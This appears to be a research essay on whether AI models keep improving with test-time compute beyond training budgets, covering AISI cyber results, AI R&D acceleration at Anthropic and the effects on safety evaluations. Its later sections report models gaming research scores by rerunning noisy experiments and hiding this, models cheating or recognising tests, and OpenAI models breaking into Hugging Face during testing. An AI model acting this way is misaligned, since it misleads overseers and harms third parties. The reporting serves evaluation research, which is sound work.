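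AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a harder successor to The Last Ones with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the simulated network had no security team and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A large advance in capability can therefore appear at a modest budget, and it is little evidence of how far a model improves beyond N.

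*AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a test of designing chip layouts, makes the same point by comparing models from different developers. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.75 on average with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 0.48 with 34.5 million. *AnalogLayoutWorld* interprets this as better use of test-time compute and suggests that most of the agents could still gain from more. But one result per model doesn't show how scores change with compute, and Astra may simply be better at the task.

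A stronger design keeps the model fixed and changes only its budget. *AutoDataBench* (2026) did this with Kimi-K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The agent had to write tasks of a suitable difficulty for another model to learn from. When its time limit rose from 45 minutes to three hours, its average score over 24 assignments nearly tripled, from 0.184 to 0.541. The extra time helped because the agent could try its drafts on the other model, see how often that model succeeded and adjust them. It could not have worked out how hard a draft was by reasoning alone. The experiment shows how much an agent can gain from time to test its work, though three hours may well be within the range Kimi-K3 was trained on.

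Other agents stop well before using their full budget. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to build cheap tools that could do a language model's job, with five million tokens for each attempt. In 39 of 60 runs, the agent declared the task complete and stopped. One of these agents opened a file too large to display in full, ignored the warning and concluded that it had 49 items to process when it had millions. It stopped with about 4.95 million tokens left. Even when agents were allowed to go over budget, their tools did not match the language model working directly. For these agents, poor judgement about when a job was finished mattered more than the token budget.

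### A plateau in every period

The broadest evidence that extra compute stops helping is an August 2026 analysis on MIRI's website by Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, then a fellow in the institute's technical governance programme. It does not necessarily represent MIRI's views. The analysis combines published benchmark scores for many models with the number of tokens each used. For each half-year of releases, Portilla sorted the results into bands by token use and averaged the ten best models in each band. In every period, the average rose with token use at first, then levelled off or fell.

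An average over different models can level off even when every model is still improving. Suppose a strong model scores 70% with 10,000 tokens and 80% with 100,000, while a weak one scores 60% with 100,000 tokens and 70% with a million. Each gains ten points from ten times the tokens. If these are the only runs, the strong model has no score at a million tokens. The average is then 70% at all three budgets, and the best score rises from 70% to 80% and falls back to 70%.

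The budgets are also much smaller than AISI's. The token counts appear to be totals for a whole benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the analysis compares models that used 111,300 and 1.6 million tokens. The benchmark has 198 multiple-choice questions, so those totals would average about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question. AISI's largest cyber runs used thousands of times as many tokens, with tools and repeated feedback from a computer system.

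Portilla's data come mainly from questions that a model answers without much outside feedback. McFadyen and colleagues also tested question sets, and found early plateaus on HealthBench and fairly late ones on Humanity's Last Exam, but continued growth on TerminalBench and the cyber tasks. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest. They disagree more directly about whether newer models gain faster from extra compute. AISI finds that they do, while Portilla finds no consistent trend.

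The same GPQA-Diamond comparison shows how much extra test-time compute is needed to make up for less training compute. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300. Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) in training takes about 1.4 orders of magnitude more test-time compute. However, the ratio of those token counts is about 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, while 1.4 orders would require a ratio of about 25. The corrected figure is still within the range of one to two orders that Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated earlier.

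No single rate is likely to hold for every task. Portilla also compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. On a scientific programming benchmark, it gained about five times as much from each additional token as the smaller model did. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more.

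The exchange rate concerns the compute for an entire training run, so it doesn't show how much went into each task. Two models could both have taken 10²⁵ FLOP to train, even if one practised on 10,000-token answers and the other on agent tasks a thousand times as long. A plateau also doesn't rule out compute extrapolation, because a model that levels off at 20N has still improved at budgets far beyond N.

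### Could the models have trained on tasks this large?

A model's largest useful budget is N multiplied by its extrapolation ceiling. Outsiders can measure this budget, but not N or the ceiling separately. The table gives the smallest ceiling that would explain each of three results, for several possible values of N. These figures hold only if N and the tests count tokens the same way, including text that the agent rereads.

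| Result | Useful budget | If N is 1 million | If N is 10 million | If N is 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's cyber tasks | 50 million | 50 | 5 | No extrapolation needed |
| The Last Ones | 100 million | 100 | 10 | No extrapolation needed |
| MirrorCode | 1 billion | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

The MirrorCode row is the least certain. AISI reports that a recent model used up to a billion tokens on MirrorCode to make progress that earlier models could not, but it is unclear how much of that progress came near the end of the run.

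Retries could also explain some late successes. An agent with 50 million tokens might start over many times and then succeed in an attempt shorter than N. AISI has some evidence against this as the main explanation, since even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens needed more of them for longer tasks. But longer tasks also tend to be harder, so they may need more retries as well as more work.

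Cost does not rule out a high N. By Tillman's definition, N is at least a given size if more than 1% of training compute goes into tasks at least that large. If a developer spends $100 million on reinforcement learning, 1% is $1 million. The table below shows, for three run sizes, how many runs $1 million would buy at the prices evaluators paid, and how many could take place one after another in 90 days.

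| Run | Cost | Duration | Runs for $1 million | Consecutive runs in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest on Zero Energy | $50 | 5.3 hours | 20,000 | 407 |
| Opus 4.7 on gotree | $251 | 14 hours | About 4,000 | 154 |
| The longest MirrorCode run | $2,600 | 19 days | About 385 | 4 |

AISI's average cyber run cost only $10, so $1 million would pay for 100,000 of them. A developer could easily afford to train its model on 50-million-token tasks. If training included tasks of that size, the cyber curves, the software results and the FrontierMath gains up to ten million tokens would be unsurprising, so none of them can establish extrapolation unless we know N. The gotree result is somewhat more likely to be extrapolation, but a 14-hour run is still short enough to allow many rounds of training.

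The 19-day run would be harder to explain through practice. A developer could run hundreds of such attempts in parallel, which might be enough to raise N under the 1% rule. But in three months, the model would have only about four chances to see the outcome of one attempt before starting the next, and the rest of training would keep changing the model during each attempt. It would probably learn most of its skill from shorter tasks or from separate pieces of long ones.

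A run's duration is an imperfect guide to how much compute the model used, because the model uses little while waiting for tests and slow software. The 19-day run lasted more than 30 times as long as the 14-hour one but cost only about ten times as much. The longer run would be strong evidence of extrapolation if the program kept passing more hidden tests into the second and third weeks. If nearly all the progress came in the first day, the remaining 18 days would show only that the agent could keep running.

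## Does it speed up AI progress?

Tillman believes that compute extrapolation probably makes "the most impressive AI capabilities" advance faster. Taken literally, that phrase refers to the best results anyone can get from AI, such as the proof of a hard theorem, rather than what an ordinary user gets for a few cents.

As reconstructed here, the argument that these models speed up AI progress needs three premises. The first is that developers can use extra test-time compute to get results now that would otherwise require a later model. The second is that they can afford that compute for the tasks that matter most. The third is that the results feed back into AI development, by speeding up research or by providing training data for the next model. If only the first two are true, results arrive earlier, but progress doesn't keep getting faster.

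### An earlier date or a faster pace

Suppose the best AI systems score 150 on some index and gain ten points a year. Developers then find that using 100 times the compute per task adds ten points. If nothing else changes, the score jumps by ten points once and then keeps rising by ten points a year. If the extra compute also doubles the speed of AI research, the score then rises by 20 points a year.

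| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
| One jump of ten points | 150 | 170 | 180 | 190 |
| Double the pace | 150 | 170 | 190 | 210 |

After one year, the jump and the faster pace would look the same. After three years, developers would be one year ahead of where they would otherwise have been with the jump, and three years ahead with the faster pace.

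Developers can also spread a jump over several years. If ten times the compute adds five points, and developers raise the budget per task tenfold every year, the score gains five points a year. But a task that cost $10 at the start would cost $10,000 after three years and $10 million after six. Developers can't keep this up for long unless prices fall or models get better at extrapolating.

### Results that would otherwise wait for the next model

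If a model doesn't extrapolate, a developer who wants to use 100N productively has to train a new one on longer tasks. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. If each had cost ten cents, the total would have been $530,000, and giving every attempt 100 times the compute would have cost $53 million. With a model that extrapolates, the developer could give one important problem 100 times the compute for $10. This example exaggerates the saving, because a developer could mix a few long tasks with many short ones, but extrapolation still makes it cheaper to try a very large budget.

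The best-known evidence that test-time compute has sped up progress comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Tillman cites this trend when discussing test-time scaling in general, mainly through long chains of thought. The trend doesn't show that any model kept improving with more test-time compute than it used in training.

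Some of the gain came in a single jump in December 2024, when o1 scored 142.7, about 7.5 points above the best non-reasoning model of the time. That is more than a year of progress at the old pace. But the record then rose another 19.8 points, or about 13 points a year, by June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. In October 2026, Epoch AI put Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, behind two other models. A steady rise of 14 points a year from the first reasoning models would have reached about 166 by then, so the faster pace has lasted for two years.

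Reasoning models may not be the whole cause of the speed-up. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI dated it to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out. Epoch AI also warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Ord tried to separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of better reasoning. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, the newer model scored 34 points higher. Six of those points came from doing better with the same number of tokens, and 28 from chains of thought up to 30 times longer. The longer chains accounted for 15 of 24 points on GPQA-Diamond and 45 of 49 on a mock version of AIME. This supports the idea that test-time compute drove much of the early progress, though Anthropic had presumably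 trained the model on chains of about that length.

Epoch AI's scores also give a rough estimate of how much sooner a buyer can get better performance by using more test-time compute. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models that use more compute on each answer than the standard versions. The last column below converts the Pro versions' score lead into months, using the trend of 14 points a year.

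| Model | Standard version | Pro version | Difference | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 147.1 | 147.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 158.6 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The gain has grown, as Tillman would expect, but even the largest is equivalent to less than three months of progress. Each score is uncertain by a few points, OpenAI does not publish how much more compute the Pro versions use, and some of the extra compute may go to parallel attempts. An average over many benchmarks is also a poor measure of performance on the hardest tasks, where the gain may be much larger, as AISI's steeper trend in cyber tasks with bigger budgets suggests.

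### Who pays, and how often

Ord thinks the cost of test-time compute is a serious obstacle. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over every user, but pays for test-time compute with each use. Major AI companies already spent more on running their models than on training them. If a new capability takes 30 times as much compute per answer, selling more answers doesn't reduce the cost of each one.

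Ord also argues that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. In OpenAI's o1 chart, 100 times the test-time compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the test-time gain would take 10,000 times the training compute. The first increases were still worthwhile because reinforcement learning started with so little compute that they barely raised the total. If it goes from 1% to 10% of the compute used for initial training, total training compute rises only from 1.01 to 1.1 times that amount. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5.

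In October 2025, Ord expected growth in compute to drive less progress than before, and more of the remaining gains to come from test-time compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, also expects a slowdown. It estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of compute. In a comment on Epoch AI's analysis, Popst also suggests that the acceleration could be temporary, since developers were expanding expensive methods from very low starting points.

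The slowdown had not happened by the middle of 2026. Between GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the record on Epoch AI's index rose 12.2 points, a rate of 18 a year. Ord's assumption that progress in initial training had stalled also looks doubtful. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) discusses OpenAI data in which successive models up to GPT-6.2 Astra kept getting better at predicting the next token of code they had not trained on. OpenAI plotted the results by date, not by training compute, so they don't show how much compute the improvement took. But they suggest that better initial training, as well as test-time compute, is speeding up progress.

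If Ord is right about reinforcement learning, compute extrapolation becomes more valuable. A developer who can't afford to train on tasks 100 times longer has a strong reason to want a model that can handle them without that training.

Falling prices weaken the objection about recurring costs. DeepSeek's R1 came out five weeks after o1 at roughly a twentieth of the price and scored only three points lower on Epoch AI's index. If the price of a given result falls tenfold every year, a result that costs $10,000 today will cost $100 in two years. People who pay the higher price get the most impressive capability early, while most users have to wait. However, newer models do not always cost less to use. GPT-5.5, for example, had higher costs on MirrorCode.

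The objection is even weaker for discoveries, because a proof, a security flaw or a faster way to train a model needs to be found only once. At $1,000 a run, answering a million customer questions a day would cost $1 billion a day. Failed runs also cost money, so if $1,000 runs solve one problem in 200, each success costs $200,000. That is still cheap for a major theorem, as long as someone can reliably tell the success from the failures.

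Some discoveries would save more money than they cost to find. Speedups of 1% to 1.5%, like those in METR's NanoGPT test, would save $1 million to $1.5 million on a $100 million training run. But improvements found on small models often fail to carry over to large ones, and testing them at full size is expensive.

### Expensive answers as training data

Distillation means training one model on the output of another. To combine it with test-time scaling, a developer lets a model use a very large amount of compute on problems whose answers a program can check. The program keeps the successful attempts, and the developer may remove their dead ends. The next model trains on these solutions. If it learns the method and not just the answers, it can solve similar problems with little compute, and the developer can use the large amount on harder ones.

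For example, suppose a model solves a type of problem in 1% of attempts, using 100,000 tokens each time. Each right answer takes ten million tokens on average. If its successor solves half of such problems using 20,000 tokens per attempt, a right answer takes an average of 40,000 tokens, or 250 times fewer. Users benefit from the first model's long search without having to repeat it every time, which is another response to Ord.

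The Go program AlphaGo Zero used a similar loop. It searched many moves ahead, trained its neural network to predict the moves the search selected, and then searched again with the better network. Go suits this method because every game has a winner. In language models, the same loop should work best for mathematics and code.

A developer can start the loop without compute extrapolation, because repeated sampling with a good checker also produces solutions to hard problems. Extrapolation helps if longer runs find solutions that sampling misses. Wu and colleagues' small model solved problems that hundreds of separate attempts had failed to solve, which is some evidence that they do.

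Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models trained to imitate reasoning that was cut off partway can learn to stop early, so the developer has to choose the training examples carefully. A model trained on badly shortened solutions might become cheaper to run but lose some of its ability to use a large compute budget.

How long the loop can keep speeding up progress depends on how much each round adds. If every round takes four months and adds five points, the loop adds 15 points a year for as long as suitable problems last. If each round adds half as much as the one before (5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on), the gains never total more than ten points, and the loop produces a single jump spread over a year or two.

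### The speed-up at Anthropic

AI could also speed up progress by doing research. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for 11 weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

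Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, METR found that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and adding models from all developers gave 1.4. Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's earlier published figure was about 1.7.

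METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for such risks, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

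Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the speed-up of Anthropic's researchers must be far greater than twofold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) notes that progress comes from both training compute and better methods, which act as "compute multipliers". If each used to contribute one unit a year and compute still adds one, better methods must add three to double the total from two units to four. If methods used to contribute two thirds of progress, they must add only 2.5 times as much as before. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

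Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. If only labour increases, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times the labour. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

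If better AI speeds up the search for still better AI, the acceleration could compound. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year. That would require AI to speed up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down, and one year of data isn't enough to tell whether it will.

Even if METR and Cotra are right, compute extrapolation may contribute little to the speed-up. A model that writes and fixes code quickly can help researchers without working beyond N. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. If that is roughly right, test-time compute matters a great deal inside these companies, but they could be using it on thousands of ordinary tasks at once.

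### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

The acceleration might be a delayed effect of reasoning training. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), written after METR's assessment, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused this. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

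Epoch AI's scores fit this account fairly well. Anthropic's best score rose 7.5 points with the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but only another 2.6 by August. It rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 a year from then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although the second rate falls to 18 if the period ends with Claude Opus 5 in July. Anthropic's scores seem to have jumped with its first reasoning model and started rising faster only later.

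If this is the explanation, it could support one part of Tillman's argument and weaken another. Tillman thinks developers began to master compute extrapolation in the year before November 2026, which is when Anthropic sped up. Better use of test-time compute might then have raised the scores directly, with little help from AI doing research. The timing is weak evidence for this, because many other things about the models changed in the same year.

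Part of the change might also be a jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR argues against a jump alone, but this fit includes a faster pace too. It would still lower the forecast, because developers can't count on another jump every year.

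Another possible cause is that Anthropic gave its researchers more compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get more done has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test their ideas. This research compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as a cause. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. If labour and research compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the growth on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, consistent with that conclusion.

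More research compute would also lower Cotra's estimate. In Cotra's model, finding better methods 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times the labour if compute for experiments follows its previous trend. If that compute also doubles, 3.1 times the labour is enough.

Experiments and AI agents can compete for the same chips, which limits how much a developer can gain by giving agents huge compute budgets. Under Cotra's assumptions, a company that moves half its research chips from experiments to agents has to double its effective labour to keep the same pace of research. Compute extrapolation would speed up research only if the agents' long runs made up for the lost experiments.

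### How well models do research on their own

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, reports a direct test of whether models can invent a useful training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. They had to beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method.

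GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training and excluding gains from methods the rules did not allow. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, despite recognizing in their notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them.

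The difficulty lay partly in carrying out an idea, not only in coming up with one. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had apparently memorised the paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several bad results.

The test covers one invention, and it fixed the budget for experiments but didn't vary how long the models could think, so it is weak evidence of what ten times the test-time compute would have added. It is still a problem for the third premise. Research should favour extrapolation because a model can measure its progress, but here the models spent much of their experimentation pursuing random variation in their scores. More attempts would give such a model more chances to get a high score by luck, and people would have to check every claim.

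Epoch AI got similar results when it tested AI models on its own office work. Researchers gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when graded against the standards for human staff. Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate its staff's jobs.

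These failures don't contradict METR, which also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life". A model that would fail alone can still help a person a lot if that person chooses the idea, gives the model the coding and checks the result.

But the work that people still have to do limits the gain. If AI takes over 80% of a researcher's work and finishes it instantly, the researcher works at most five times as fast. To reach Cotra's tenfold estimate, people's remaining work, including checking the AI's claims, can take at most a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. Models that exaggerate their results make this harder because their claims need more checking. Epoch AI plans to repeat its invention test with other papers. Testing each model with several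 token budgets would show whether longer work produces better methods or only luckier scores.

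## What it does to safety evaluations

Developers usually test a leading AI model before release to see whether it could help someone cause serious harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Government institutes and independent organisations run similar tests. Tillman believes that compute extrapolation makes these evaluations "much harder". The argument below is a reconstruction, based mostly on the work of people who run such tests.

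### Losing a natural place to stop

If a model stops improving at N compute per task, its developer can test it at N and learn roughly how well it can do in a single attempt. An attacker with a far larger budget could not get much more out of one run. If the model keeps improving beyond N, the developer has no such stopping point, because a run at 10N or 1,000N may succeed where every run at N failed.

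Testing at N takes little compute compared with training. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training, so 500 test attempts at N would add only about 0.01% to the compute those used. At 1,000N, 500 attempts would add 9%. Tillman thinks some ceilings may be as high as 1,000,000N, where 500 attempts would take 94 times as much compute as all the training attempts together.

Even without extrapolation, a test at N can miss what a model can do, because an attacker can try many times. Suppose an evaluator makes 500 attempts to break into one system and all fail. The true success rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence, and an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would almost certainly get in. The evaluator can calculate this risk in advance if the attempts are independent. Extrapolation is harder to allow for because it changes the success rate of each attempt.

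Some tests may also stop short of N, as AISI's 50-million-token cyber runs may have. A developer could fix this by testing at N, but outside evaluators can't tell how large N is.

The loss of a stopping point matters only if four other things are true. Someone must be able to run the model with more compute than the evaluators used. Scores must still be rising at the largest amount of compute tested. Evaluators must be unable to predict the results of larger runs from smaller ones. Developers must rely on the scores when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards.

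### How much an attacker could spend

*OpenAI Learns to Limbo* quotes a post by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. Developers typically evaluate cyber, biological and other misuse risks before releasing a model, and may delay the release if the model crosses a capability threshold. If capability depends on test-time compute, Brown asks, "at what inference budget should safety evaluations be run?"

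An attacker has an advantage because evaluators must spread their money over many tasks. At $1 per million tokens, a price in line with AISI's cyber runs, an evaluator with $500,000 can make five attempts at each of 100 tasks, using a billion tokens ($1,000) per attempt. An attacker with the same money and one target can spend 500 times as much on a single attempt, and one with $10 million can spend 10,000 times as much.

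A single agent would struggle to use that much money, though. Opus 4.7 cost $251 for 14 hours of work on the program gotree, or about $18 an hour. At that rate it would take more than 60 years to spend $10 million. To spend it in three weeks, the attacker would have to run about 1,000 agents at once. If the agents worked separately, evaluators could estimate the danger from the success rate of one agent. If they worked together, the estimate would depend on how well results from small groups of agents extrapolate to larger groups, which researchers have barely tested.

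At the same rate, running one agent continuously for a month would cost about $13,000. Evaluators can afford a few runs of that length, so for a single agent, time is a bigger obstacle than money.

Falling prices make the problem worse because a capability too expensive for most people today may become widely accessible, as AISI points out. If prices fell tenfold a year, an attacker with $100,000 could after two years buy what costs $10 million at release. Pre-release tests would have to cover $10 million of spending, especially for open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw once released.

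The developer of a closed model can also limit what each customer spends, and an account that spends millions of dollars attacking one network should be easy to notice. An attacker could split the work among many accounts or steal the model, but either would take extra effort.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing models at both low and high compute budgets, because high-budget results indicate what well-resourced groups could do and low-budget results indicate what almost anyone could do. A model that can write a working attack for $5 may be more dangerous than one that needs $50,000.

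### Whether scores are still rising when tests stop

The evidence that scores keep rising with more test-time compute is strong for cyberattacks. In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis, all ten models were still improving on AISI's hacking exercises at the compute limit. A hacking agent also gets constant feedback, since it can try an exploit and see whether it works.

The evidence is weaker for other dangers. AISI suggests that gains may be smaller where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to wait for laboratory results, which more test-time compute could not replace. The early plateaus on HealthBench also suggest smaller gains, although answering medical questions is very different from planning laboratory work.

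A plateau can also come from the way evaluators set up a test. McFadyen and colleagues list step caps, time limits and poor handling of long records as possible causes, and their results suggest that a limit on submissions could be another. On TerminalBench, models needed five submissions to get 90% of the benefit of resubmitting when they were told whether each answer was right, and 14 when they weren't. An evaluator who withheld feedback and allowed only five submissions would therefore have missed some of the gain. The researchers also kept their methods deliberately simple, so they present their results as a lower bound on what the models can do.

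A developer could benefit from testing with too little compute. *OpenAI Learns to Limbo* argues that GPT-5.6 Sol was far from its limit on one of OpenAI's charts and would have matched or beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 with a larger token budget. The commentary repeats a suggestion from social media that this could be a deliberate "bench-min" strategy, in which a company makes a model look harmless so that it can release it. That is speculation, and a company could stop testing early for ordinary reasons, such as cost. OpenAI also published the whole curve, so readers could see that performance was still rising, which a single score would not have shown.

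### Running out of hard tasks

Large compute budgets reveal little if the tasks are too easy. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that METR's software tasks were close to that point by March 2026. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, in half its attempts, tasks that take a person about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is about 3.6 doublings above the bottom. METR's chart had shown the length of tasks that models could complete doubling every four months, so the interval covered more than a year of progress. The set had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of measuring it.

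METR published new results in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on skills that matter for AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

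Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one test, the models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

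Longer tasks cost more to prepare. METR measures how long a task takes a person by having people do it. At $100 an hour, a task that takes a month of full-time work (160 hours) costs $16,000 per person. Having three people do each of 50 such tasks would cost $2.4 million before any model was tested.

Open-ended tasks are hard to score because no program can check the answers. If a researcher needs two hours to grade each result, plotting a capability curve from 500 separate runs at each of four compute budgets would take 4,000 hours of grading, or about two years of one person's work, regardless of the price of compute.

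If Tillman is right that models extrapolate further where they can recognise small improvements, extra compute may help least on the tasks that are hardest to score. A model that can't tell a useful evaluation from a useless one has little to guide its revisions. Poor measurements of judgement would then miss less extrapolation than poor measurements of coding or hacking. To check this, evaluators would have to repeat the judgement tasks with several compute budgets.

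In early December, METR's researchers suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that they made the suggestion in a note about an apparent conflict in the data. OpenAI's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, broke from their earlier trend, but Epoch AI's index and another called MCI, which METR uses, did not. METR calls the explanation a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual research. If the hypothesis is correct, comparing two models at a single token budget can misrepresent the gap between them.

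### Too little time and access

Independent testers often have little time with a model before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days instead of weeks. Testers also often share one connection, and its usage limits stop them from running large evaluations in time.

Limits on tokens per minute can constrain an evaluation more than its cost does. An evaluation with 500 attempts of 50 million tokens each uses 25 billion tokens, which would cost $25,000 at $1 per million. To finish in five days, the testers would need about 3.5 million tokens a minute. With a limit of one million a minute, they would need more than 17 days.

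Testers also can't speed up one long run by using more machines, and runs are getting longer. According to slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and its model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while agent systems now run for days or weeks. A long test may not finish before the next model comes out. A three-month test that began when Anthropic released Opus 4.5 would still have been running when Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later.

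A model can also change before its developer releases it. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview, and the later one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks. Results from the earlier version would have understated what the later one could do, even at the same budget.

The test material can be expensive too. Axios describes a request to EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder cyber benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, its chief executive, said one flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million. EquiStamp would also have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. One AI company told Canal that its model could simply look for new flaws on the open internet.

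Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when they are being tested. Cheating can make a score too high, and behaving differently during a test can make it too low. More compute doesn't fix either problem, and a longer run may give a model more time to notice that it is in a test environment.

Longer tests may also be more dangerous. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing to begin during training. That would give them more time for long runs, although they would be testing an unfinished model.

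Chan says evaluators have to stay on good terms with developers, who give access voluntarily, and thinks this leads to short deadlines and limited access. Extrapolation makes this dependence on developers more serious, because only the developer knows N and can run the model without usage limits.

### How scores affect releases

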